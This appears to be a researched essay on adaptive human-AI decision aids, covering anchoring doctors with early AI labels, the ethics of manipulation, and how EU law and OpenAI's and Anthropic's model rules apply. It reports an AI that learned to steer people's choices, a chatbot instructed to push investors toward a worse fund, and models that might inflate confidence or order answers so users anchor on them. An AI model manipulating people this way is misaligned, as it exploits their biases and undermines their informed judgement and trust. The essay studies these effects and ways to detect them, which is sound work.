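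In the meta-analysis, the overall loss disappeared among studies from 2022 and 2023, but a newer analysis by the same researchers suggests that teams haven't become better at working with AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. Their October 2026 results include 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, people or AI.

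The second figure comes from the 171 effect sizes for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The analysis excludes simple predictive models like those in Ma's and Rastogi's experiments, so it doesn't test their schemes directly, but it suggests that combining human and machine judgement remains a problem even with more capable AI.

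Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. They compared separate studies, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, but it is a plausible alternative to having both judge the same case. For example, a dermatologist could ask about symptoms and examine the skin while the AI analysed the photograph.

Berger and colleagues tested another alternative, in which a person and the AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Across ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The second person tended to confirm the AI when it was right, whereas people who had already answered were reluctant to switch. People shown advice were better at rejecting the AI's mistakes, but the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. The method avoids anchoring and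 doesn't require estimating each person's ability, but it needs a second person whenever the first disagrees with the AI.

### Experts, language models and long-term use

No one seems to have published a replication of Ma and colleagues' trial. A useful replication would include one group that always answered first, another that answered first on randomly chosen tasks, and enough participants to compare open with implicit designs.

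There also seem to be no trials of Adaptive Workflow or Adaptive Recommendation with experts. Srinivasan and Thomason's study of doctors comes closest, but it had only 20 in each group, used synthetic patients, and adapted the interface to the doctors' trust. Ma and colleagues caution that experts making high-stakes decisions may think differently from lay people guessing incomes. An experienced dermatologist may also have more knowledge that the AI lacks, which would increase the possible gain in joint accuracy but make it harder for a system to estimate when she is right.

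Evidence from real language models is similarly limited. Srinivasan and Thomason repeated their science task with Llama-3.1-8B, using two groups of 30 people. When people disagreed with the model and their trust was high or low, the adaptive explanations raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%. Nobody appears to have tested a scheme that chooses when to show people a language model's answer based on whether the person or the model is more likely to be right.

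All these trials lasted a single session, so they can't show whether the benefits persist. *When not to help* models repeated use, with an AI that chooses at each step whether to offer advice, but only mathematically. People's responses are likely to change as they learn how a scheme behaves. Participants seemed to become sceptical within 20 cases in Ma and colleagues' study and within 40 in Rastogi and colleagues', and a dermatologist might see that many lesions in a few days.

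## Whether steering people through their biases is manipulation

Even if an adaptive scheme makes users more accurate, some people will object that it gets users to accept advice partly by controlling when they see it. Suppose a dermatologist opens the file of a patient with a dark mole. From her record on similar moles, the system estimates that she has a 65% chance of diagnosing this one correctly. It gives the AI an 80% chance, so it shows her the AI's label, "malignant", as soon as the file opens. She looks at the label, then at the photograph, and orders a biopsy. For the next patient, the system rates her above the AI, so it waits for her diagnosis before showing the label. The hospital wants to miss fewer cancers, but it hasn't told her about the estimates or why the order changes.

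Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion, which works through threats or force, and from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons. They disagree about which influences in between are manipulation. Few think manipulation is always wrong, so calling the hospital's scheme manipulative would not settle whether the hospital should use it.

### The defence of steering

The defence starts from the point that no timing of advice is neutral. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) argues that default rules, framing effects and starting points inevitably affect what people choose. Thaler and Sunstein concluded elsewhere that organisations should ask how to influence people rather than whether to. By that reasoning, the hospital may as well time the advice to favour whoever is more likely to be right.

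The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies to this argument. Passengers on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. The comparison shows that inevitability isn't enough to defend the hospital's scheme, though it doesn't show that the scheme is wrong, because the hospital means the dermatologist no harm. The hospital also has choices that the argument leaves out. It has to use some order, but it could use the same one for everybody, let each doctor pick, or explain why the order changes.

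Defenders can add that the scheme helps the dermatologist diagnose correctly, which is what she wants. *Algorithmic Nudging* (Schmauder, Karpus and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes nudges that benefit the person being nudged from those that benefit society or the nudger, and notes that people seem to accept the first kind most readily. A scheme that prevents her mistakes is easier to defend than one that saves the hospital money.

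A good aim doesn't rule out manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who is tempted to return to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be doing the right thing overall, but it would have been better to find another way. The same reasoning applies to the hospital, because in Ma and colleagues' trial, openly displaying both likelihoods did about as well as steering.

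### Whether the doctor can easily disagree

The dermatologist can still reject the label, and defenders of nudges often treat this as enough to preserve her freedom. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, argued that an influence preserves freedom of choice only if people can also resist it without much effort. They must be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from giving in to it, and nothing in their situation should seriously weaken either ability, as time pressure, stress, fatigue, distraction and deference to a perceived authority do. Saghai calls an influence that keeps every option open but is hard to resist a "behavioural prod". In one of his examples, an investigator led people to believe falsely that they had loved asparagus as children, which made them want to eat more of it.

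By Saghai's standard, the same screen could be a nudge in the morning and a prod at the end of a long clinic. Showing advice first, as Ganapini and colleagues describe it, makes the problem worse because they want the recommendation to appear before the person has had time to form an answer. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, the AI's estimates also influenced pathologists more when time was short. Anchoring may therefore work best when Saghai would not call it a nudge.

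The dermatologist's lack of an opinion about this mole when the label appears also matters. Saghai's test is whether someone could easily refuse to go along if she didn't want to, and a person with no view has no wish to refuse. He therefore doesn't count shaping an entirely new view as a nudge, though he thinks it may sometimes be permissible. Her case is borderline, since her training would probably have led her to some diagnosis without the label. In a reply to critics, Saghai (2013) reworded the test as whether the person can easily resist, which is easier to apply to her. Asking for her diagnosis before showing the label would remove the difficulty, because she would already have a view.

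Honesty matters too. Saghai argues that mental shortcuts serve people fairly well when the cues around them are accurate. If the label comes first only when the AI is the better judge, relying on it is a decent shortcut. Inflating the AI's displayed confidence, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did, gives people a false cue when they expect the truth. This would fail Saghai's test even if it made them more accurate.

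Saghai thinks some choices need more protection than others. Some decisions, such as those about the end of life, matter so much to a person's control over her own life that even a nudge that is easy to resist may be too much. Many everyday choices need no special protection. This makes steering easier to defend when someone is judging whether a mole is malignant than when a patient is deciding whether to have it removed.

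### What the main accounts of manipulation imply

Manipulation is often said to bypass reason. If that means the person doesn't deliberate at all, as in the popular idea of subliminal advertising, the hospital is not manipulating anyone, because the dermatologist still examines the photograph and thinks about it. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. If she gives the label extra weight because it came first, that would count, since the timing of a label is not evidence about a mole. But dressing well for a job interview would count too, since one good outfit is weak evidence about a candidate, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

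Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The dermatologist sees the label, but she doesn't know that the system timed it to make her more likely to accept it. By this definition, the hospital is manipulating her and could stop by telling her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definition doesn't fit cases like nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss but which many people consider manipulative.

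Klenk thinks that manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person why she should do what they want. This is close to indifference to the truth, but the hospital cares a great deal whether the label is true and may still not care whether the dermatologist can see why she should believe it. Her best reason to follow the label is that the AI does better than she does on moles like this one, but the hospital never tells her this. If it gave her that comparison along with the label, Klenk's charge would be much weaker.

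Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone a belief, emotion or pattern of attention that he himself considers faulty. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this account the most significant attempt to clarify the concept. On this account, whether a hospital manipulates its dermatologists by showing them the label early depends on what it believes the label will do. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI too little weight, and a hospital that expects the same of its dermatologists may show the label early to correct that mistake, which isn't trickery. But the hospital is tricking them if it expects the early label to make them give the AI too much weight, and welcomes this because the AI is usually right. Renzo would go further, since he thinks that getting someone to do the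 right thing for the wrong reason can also be manipulation.

The table shows how these accounts apply to three versions of the case. In the third, a clinic that profits from biopsies secretly shows "malignant" labels first, whether or not the AI is the better judge.

| Account | Hospital keeps the scheme secret | Hospital explains the scheme | Clinic wants to sell biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing all deliberation | No | No | No |
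| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes, if the early label still has a pull | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Trickery | Only if the hospital expects to distort her judgement | Only if the hospital expects to distort her judgement | Yes |

The strictest account doesn't classify even the clinic's conduct as manipulation, which is a good reason to reject it. The other accounts agree that the clinic is manipulative but disagree about the hospital. Cohen argues that no single definition will work, and that influences are more or less manipulative depending on features such as whether they are secret and whether they exploit psychological weaknesses. On that view, the hospital's scheme is mildly manipulative, and explaining it would make it less so.

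### Why answer first is easier to defend

Asking the dermatologist for her diagnosis before showing her the label, instead of after, prompts her to think about the mole herself. Nudges like this, which prompt slow thinking, leave people more in charge of their choices. Ganapini and colleagues accept that nudges aimed at fast thinking do little for autonomy, because people are more passive and let the nudge guide them. In their example scheme, they want to use fast-thinking nudges only when really needed.

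The contrast is weaker if designers ask for an answer first because people tend to stick with answers they have committed to. The designers are then using the dermatologist's attachment to her own first guess, much as they use her attachment to the AI's label in other cases. The system also uses the same undisclosed estimates to pick which cases need an answer first. Asking in every case would avoid this second problem, but the system would no longer be adaptive.

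The evidence also favours having people answer first, since Ma and colleagues' trial had no comparison that could show whether anchoring helped. Anchoring is therefore the part of the scheme with the least evidence behind it, as well as the hardest to justify.

### Secret rankings and responsibility

To decide when to show the label, the system has to rank the dermatologist against the AI. She never sees the ranking, so she can't correct it if her record is out of date or the system has mixed up her strengths. Her employer could also be tempted to use the data in her next performance review, although the system collected it to time its advice.

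Ma and colleagues kept such estimates implicit partly because seeing them could distort a doctor's confidence. The hospital could prevent that without secrecy by telling its doctors that the estimates exist and letting them look up their own and correct mistakes, while keeping the numbers off the screen during a consultation.

A related worry is that the dermatologist is held responsible for a decision that the interface made more likely. Suppose she would accept 40 out of 100 wrong labels if she answered before seeing them, and 70 if she saw them first. Showing her the labels first then causes 30 extra errors, but nobody can tell which of the 70 they are, so each one looks like her own mistake. Her patients are affected too, because they agree to treatment believing that she formed her own view.

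Defenders can reply that the doctor was free to disagree, and that the same scheme prevents other mistakes she would have been blamed for. Hospitals also influence diagnoses through staffing levels and the length of appointments, and doctors remain responsible for what they decide on a busy day. This is fair, but she and anyone reviewing her work know when she was short of time, while neither knows that a system chose when to show her the label. Philosophers have hardly explored whether everyday manipulation makes people less responsible for what they do. In the meantime, the hospital could record the order and the two estimates for every case, and accept some responsibility for errors that follow a label shown first.

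### Skills and unknown mechanisms

De Jong's concern about clinicians losing skills is also an ethical objection, because the hospital gains accuracy today partly by leaving the dermatologist less skilled in ten years. The scheme could even prolong the skill gap that justifies it. If she gets little practice on the moles she finds hard, she stays worse at them than the AI, so the system keeps showing her the label first.

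The reply is that limiting someone's independence for a while can increase it later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her ability to think critically. FASCAI similarly makes weaker people answer first so that they learn. This reply works only for schemes that teach people, so a hospital that uses the early label purely to raise accuracy can't rely on it.

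Schmauder and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that designers may not know why a nudge works. They describe an experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues in which people repeatedly chose between two options that paid out equally often. Without being programmed to exploit particular biases, an AI learned to time the rewards so that people picked its target option 70% of the time instead of 50%, adapting its strategy to each person.

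Not knowing the mechanism makes side effects hard to fix. When energy companies made a green tariff the default for new homes, the households that kept it were poorer on average than those that switched to a cheaper one. If the poorer households took the default as official advice, the remedy might be to find out why richer ones ignored it. If they were too busy to choose, it might be better to drop the default and give them time to decide. Similarly, if junior doctors accept too many early labels, a hospital needs to know whether they are deferring to the machine or running out of time.

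A hospital could reply that Adaptive Workflow is not a black box. Its designers chose the rule that sets the order and can say what effect they expected. But they don't know whether an early label works by anchoring people or by leading them to examine the case less. The objection is stronger against systems that learn how to present advice by trial and error, such as the one Gao and colleagues trained on simulated people.

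### The same system in a seller's hands

An adaptive scheme combines a prediction of how people will respond to advice, a way to change that response, and a goal. A company could replace the goal of accuracy with sales and keep the rest, and the user would see much the same screen. Similarly, after examining 65 papers, Wall, Matzen and colleagues argue in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* that the same design choices that support justified trust in visual displays of AI results can also mislead people. In one experiment, for example, explanations containing no extra information raised trust as much as real ones.

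An experiment from August 2026 shows how much the goal matters. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg asked people to decide how much to invest and then choose between two funds that followed the same invented share index but charged different fees. For almost any amount invested, one fund would leave the investor with more money whatever happened to the index, but this was hard to see. Participants earned real money from their choices.

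Some participants chose a fund alone. Others chatted with GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote either the better or the worse fund. A third group chatted with a person who earned a commission if the participant picked a particular fund. The table shows how many chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
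| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The ordinary chatbot therefore raised the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending on its instructions. Competence gave little protection, since among people who had invested larger amounts, the share who chose correctly fell from 87.7% without advice to 48.4% when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

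The chatbot influenced people by arguing, not by timing its advice, so the experiment doesn't measure the strength of anchoring. It is still relevant because people followed the chatbot whether or not it served their interests, so they could not reliably tell whose interests it served. The human advisers also misled people, which suggests that the danger lies in persuasive advice generally. A hospital shouldn't have to give up a useful scheme because a seller could abuse something similar. But whether the scheme is justified depends on its goal, which a doctor can't check by looking at the screen.

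Sellers may exploit people's biases without bad intentions. Schmauder and colleagues describe experiments in which advisers competed for a client who was betting on uncertain events. Dishonest advisers attracted more clients than honest ones, because people were impressed by anyone who happened to predict an unlikely result correctly. An AI that a company trains simply to keep its users could also learn to win them over with dishonest predictions.

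Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms should not recommend a product that leaves customers worse off in every circumstance than an equivalent one, unless they can document why it suits a particular customer. An auditor could check an adaptive scheme in a similar way, by testing whether it showed advice first only in the kinds of cases where the AI had the better record.

### Whether steering would survive disclosure

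In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein propose a limit called the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. The hospital could probably defend showing doctors the AI's answer first when the AI has the better record. A harder requirement is that the scheme should still work once the doctors know about it.

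Knowing about an anchor doesn't necessarily weaken it. Schmauder and colleagues cite an experiment that asked one group whether Gandhi had died before or after the age of 9, and another whether he had died before or after 140. The groups' average estimates of his age at death were 50 and 67, although neither number in the questions was a plausible answer. If telling doctors about the early label destroys its effect, the hospital's scheme depended on secrecy. If the effect survives because doctors can't resist it, the scheme is public but fails Saghai's test of easy resistance. Ideally, doctors would follow the early label because they had heard the reason for it and agreed.

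Greubel and colleagues tested one kind of disclosure. In the version with the bank's chatbot, investors knew that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice of fund. The chatbot influenced them as much as before, but they did not know which fund earned the bonus, so the disclosure gave them no way to correct for the chatbot's influence. The researchers also cite a study by Salvi and colleagues in which labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's success in selling them.

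In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues found that more specific warnings had a large effect. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, while the chatbot secretly tried to talk them into a harmful view. For about half the participants, the interface interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot might be manipulative. The interface also marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and people could click to see how the tactic worked and what hidden aim it might serve.

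People's beliefs moved 15.30 points towards the chatbot's view on a 100-point scale without the warnings, and 3.30 points with them. Trust in the chatbot's good intentions was also lower with the warnings, at 3.51 out of 7 compared with 5.02. People's intention to act on the advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of the chatbot did, so some apparently planned to follow advice from a source they distrusted.

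A manipulative scheme may therefore stop working once it is disclosed in detail, but a well-meant one might still work. The warnings revealed a harmful aim as well as the tactics, and people may have reacted mainly to the aim, whereas the hospital would be disclosing a helpful one. Disclosure would also be easier for the hospital, because it already knows when its system has put the label first, and why. Smith and colleagues took their labels for the tactics from the chatbot's own plans, because a language model that had to detect the tactics from the conversation hardly ever agreed with human judges.

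Neither study tested telling people that the order of work changes. Rastogi and colleagues' experiment on thinking time comes closer. Their timing rule set longer waits based on the AI's confidence, and it helped people catch the AI's mistakes only when the interface also showed that confidence.

Disclosure would also let the dermatologist infer whether the system rates her or the AI as more likely to be right about this mole. The label appears immediately if the AI is rated higher, and the screen is blank at first if she is. She could then take the rating into account or ignore it, as she could if the system displayed both likelihoods. The hospital would still choose when she sees the label, but it would also give her a reason to follow it.

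## What the law and AI developers' own rules allow

Adaptive Workflow is probably legal in the European Union as long as it makes doctors more accurate, because the EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only where it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act's rule on human oversight is harder to satisfy. Showing advice first relies on a bias, and the rule requires that people who oversee high-risk AI be able to stay aware of that bias. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their own models restrict how a model may influence people but leave a hospital fairly free to arrange what its screens show.

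### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited practices and has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its ban on manipulation covers selling, supplying or using an AI system, but only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
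2. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU AI Act doesn't define manipulative techniques. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe them as techniques that undermine people's autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or other weaknesses, and exclude ordinary persuasion from the ban. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its briefing *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

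*Regulating AI*, by Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, uses psychology to make the legal terms more concrete. It defines manipulation as distorting the way people judge, and deception as giving them false information to judge by, with results that may not be in their interests. The five manipulative techniques it lists include anchoring, social conformity and status quo bias, which is our preference for leaving things as they are. One example of anchoring is a news service that presents a particular viewpoint first to influence how readers interpret the rest. Showing an AI's label first is similar. Inflating the AI's displayed confidence, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did, is closer to deception.

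Adaptive Workflow isn't subliminal, because the doctor can see the label. Even a subliminal technique can be harmless. Zhong and colleagues describe a tutoring system by Chalfoun and Frasson that flashed the correct answer for 33 milliseconds. Students who got this help outperformed those who didn't. The ban presumably wouldn't cover such a system, because better test results are not significant harm.

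The same reasoning protects the hospital that times labels to catch more cancers, but not completely. Some patients will get a wrong diagnosis because their doctor saw a wrong label first, and the Act covers harm to people other than the person being influenced. It's unclear whether the hospital could defend this harm by pointing to the larger number of patients the scheme helped. If its estimates were so poor that doctors missed more cancers overall, the hospital would lose that defence. A clinic that used early labels to sell unnecessary biopsies would have a much weaker case.

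It is also uncertain whether an early label "appreciably" impairs a doctor's ability to make an informed decision. She has the photograph and the patient in front of her, and the evidence that order affects final decisions is weak. A regulator would have to show that she decided differently because of when the label appeared, which would be difficult without an experiment.

Zhong and colleagues worried that the word "purposefully" would let developers escape the ban by claiming they had triggered people's biases by accident. They proposed deleting the word and requiring audits before a product goes on sale. The final Act kept it, but the Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, interprets the ban as applying even when nobody intended to manipulate. This interpretation matters most for systems that learn by trial and error how to present advice, because a designer who deliberately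 chose anchoring could hardly claim it was an accident.

A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The June 2023 draft that Zhong and colleagues analysed counted known or predicted personality traits among these vulnerabilities, but the final text covers only age, disability and social or economic situation. Cognitive biases that nearly everyone has don't fit any of these categories.

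The Act gives researchers more freedom. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), it does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, except real-world testing. It would therefore not cover an online trial with invented stakes, like most of the experiments on AI advice, but it might cover a hospital pilot with real patients.

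### Keeping overseers aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI, which includes most AI for diagnosing disease and many tools for hiring people or assessing their creditworthiness. The maker must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it automatically or too much, especially if its recommendations inform people's decisions.

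This doesn't forbid an interface that exploits automation bias. A maker could argue that a training session and a page in the manual are enough to keep doctors aware of the bias. But if the manual warned about over-reliance without mentioning that the screen times its labels to increase it, doctors wouldn't know that the design was encouraging the bias. The maker would have a stronger case if it explained the changing order, marked the cases where it deliberately put the label first, and measured how often doctors accepted wrong labels in those cases.

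Even with full disclosure, catching the AI's mistakes conflicts with making fewer mistakes overall. In the earlier invented example of steering, the AI was right in 45 of the 50 cases where it was the better judge. The table shows the results for those 50 cases under each order of work.

| | Answer first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers that people accept (of 5) | 2 | 3.5 |
| Right AI answers that people accept (of 45) | 33.75 | 40.5 |
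| Correct final decisions (of 50) | 36.75 | 42 |

Showing the AI's advice first leads to about five more correct decisions, although people catch only half as many of the AI's errors. The maker could argue that Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, which the scheme does. A regulator could reply that someone who accepts 70% of an AI's mistakes is not overseeing it effectively. The article's wording partly supports both arguments.

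The answer-first design, in which the doctor makes her diagnosis before seeing the label, is easier to reconcile with Article 14 because she can check the label against her own diagnosis. Using it throughout would need less justification but would give up the extra accuracy in this example.

In December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind the maker of the dermatologist's system. The original timetable set August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. For hiring and credit tools, the original date was August 2026 and the proposed one is December 2027, so whether their makers already have to comply depends on whether the postponement was adopted. The ban on manipulation already applies to all of these systems. Complying with the high-risk rules doesn't exempt anyone from it, since Inside Privacy's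 *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that using a high-risk system can also be a prohibited practice.

Adaptive Workflow may raise a further problem because it estimates how good each doctor is. AI that evaluates workers' performance is high-risk under the Act, but it's unclear whether this includes an estimate that only changes the order in which information appears on a screen. EU data protection law is clearer, and would generally require the hospital to tell doctors that it was collecting data about their performance and why, and to give them access to that data if they asked. This would make it hard to keep the scheme secret from them.

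### Rules on deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans manipulative design more broadly, without requiring significant harm. It prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it covers only services that publish their users' content, such as social networks and online marketplaces. That excludes hospital software, and a chatbot that replies privately to one person doesn't clearly qualify.

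Consumer law applies to more AI products. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive restricts practices that materially distort consumers' economic decisions. It could apply to Ganapini and colleagues' example of an AI that puts a product in a customer's cart, particularly if the shop chose the product for its profit margin. The directive doesn't protect a doctor who uses AI for work, because she isn't acting as a consumer.

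A 2016 US federal statute exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, but only if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and the maker doesn't intend them to rely primarily on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so it wouldn't cover a system that assesses images of skin lesions. A program that recommended drugs from a patient's written records might qualify. But if its maker chose to show the recommendation first so that doctors would follow it more often, the maker would find it harder to claim that it didn't intend them to rely on the program.

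### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. One of them is human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that encouraged people to depend on it while their own judgement got worse would conflict with this value.

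*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out overlooked consequences or encourage someone to think again, for example before they send an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

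Adaptive Workflow partly passes this test, because its predictions about a doctor never replace her own diagnosis. But OpenAI wants its models to give people relevant considerations openly, and the doctor never learns that the system rated the AI above her.

In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI also promised not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that these "red line" principles are unchanged. They could apply to a hospital's interface as well as to a model's replies, but philosophers dispute whether timing a label counts as manipulation.

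Anthropic's rules deal with biases more directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to think and behave. Claude may try to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It should never use "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". It should also avoid misleading framing, selective emphasis, and expressing more or less confidence than it has. Askell and colleagues are particularly cautious about Claude nudging people towards its own views, because it talks to so many people that this could have an outsized effect on society.

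Askell and colleagues think depending on AI can be healthy, much like depending on doctors and encyclopedias whose accuracy people can't easily check, if trust responds to how reliable the AI is. They also want people's reliance to be something they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. A dermatologist who wants to keep her diagnostic skills would be in a similar position.

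Askell and colleagues suggest a test for manipulation. Claude should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or if it expects them to be upset when they find out. A model that asked a dermatologist for an opinion before giving its own, and explained why, would easily pass this test.

### When the designer or the model chooses the timing

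These rules apply differently to a designer's choices than to a model's. Suppose Claude labels each lesion honestly, and the hospital's software controls when the label appears. Claude hasn't tried to exploit anyone's bias. Its honesty rules cover only its own assertions, and Askell and colleagues want it to let businesses make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. They forbid businesses to make Claude use "genuinely deceptive tactics that could harm users", but an honest label that appears early for an undisclosed reason may not be deceptive enough to count.

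It would be different if Claude discussed the case with the dermatologist and stated its diagnosis first because it expected her to anchor on it. Claude would then be choosing how to present its advice in order to exploit a bias. The table applies the rules to this and three other designs. Whether the designer or the model makes that choice matters less under the AI Act, because the companies that supply and use the system are responsible for it either way.

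| Design | AI Act's ban on manipulation | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's software times an honest label | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Unclear, because of the red line on manipulation | Probably allowed as a product decision |
| The hospital tells the model to sound surer than it is | Deceptive, but banned only if the other conditions hold | Conflicts with honesty | Not allowed |
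| The model puts its answer first so that the user anchors on it | Possibly manipulative, but banned only if the other conditions hold | Conflicts with human agency | Not allowed |
| The model asks for the user's answer first and explains why | Allowed | Fits human agency | Allowed |

Many decision aids fall outside OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. Ma and colleagues used a simple statistical model, and a medical device company's skin-lesion classifier would have no connection to OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Published rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live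 up to their intentions.

Breaches would be hard to detect, because a model that puts the answer first to help a busy reader could produce the same reply as one that does so to create an anchor. Testers could describe the same lesion to a model many times, changing only what they say about the user's expertise. If the model expressed more confidence in its diagnosis to users it considered less expert, that would be hard to explain innocently. A change in the order alone would be more ambiguous, since answering first may help a student more than a specialist.
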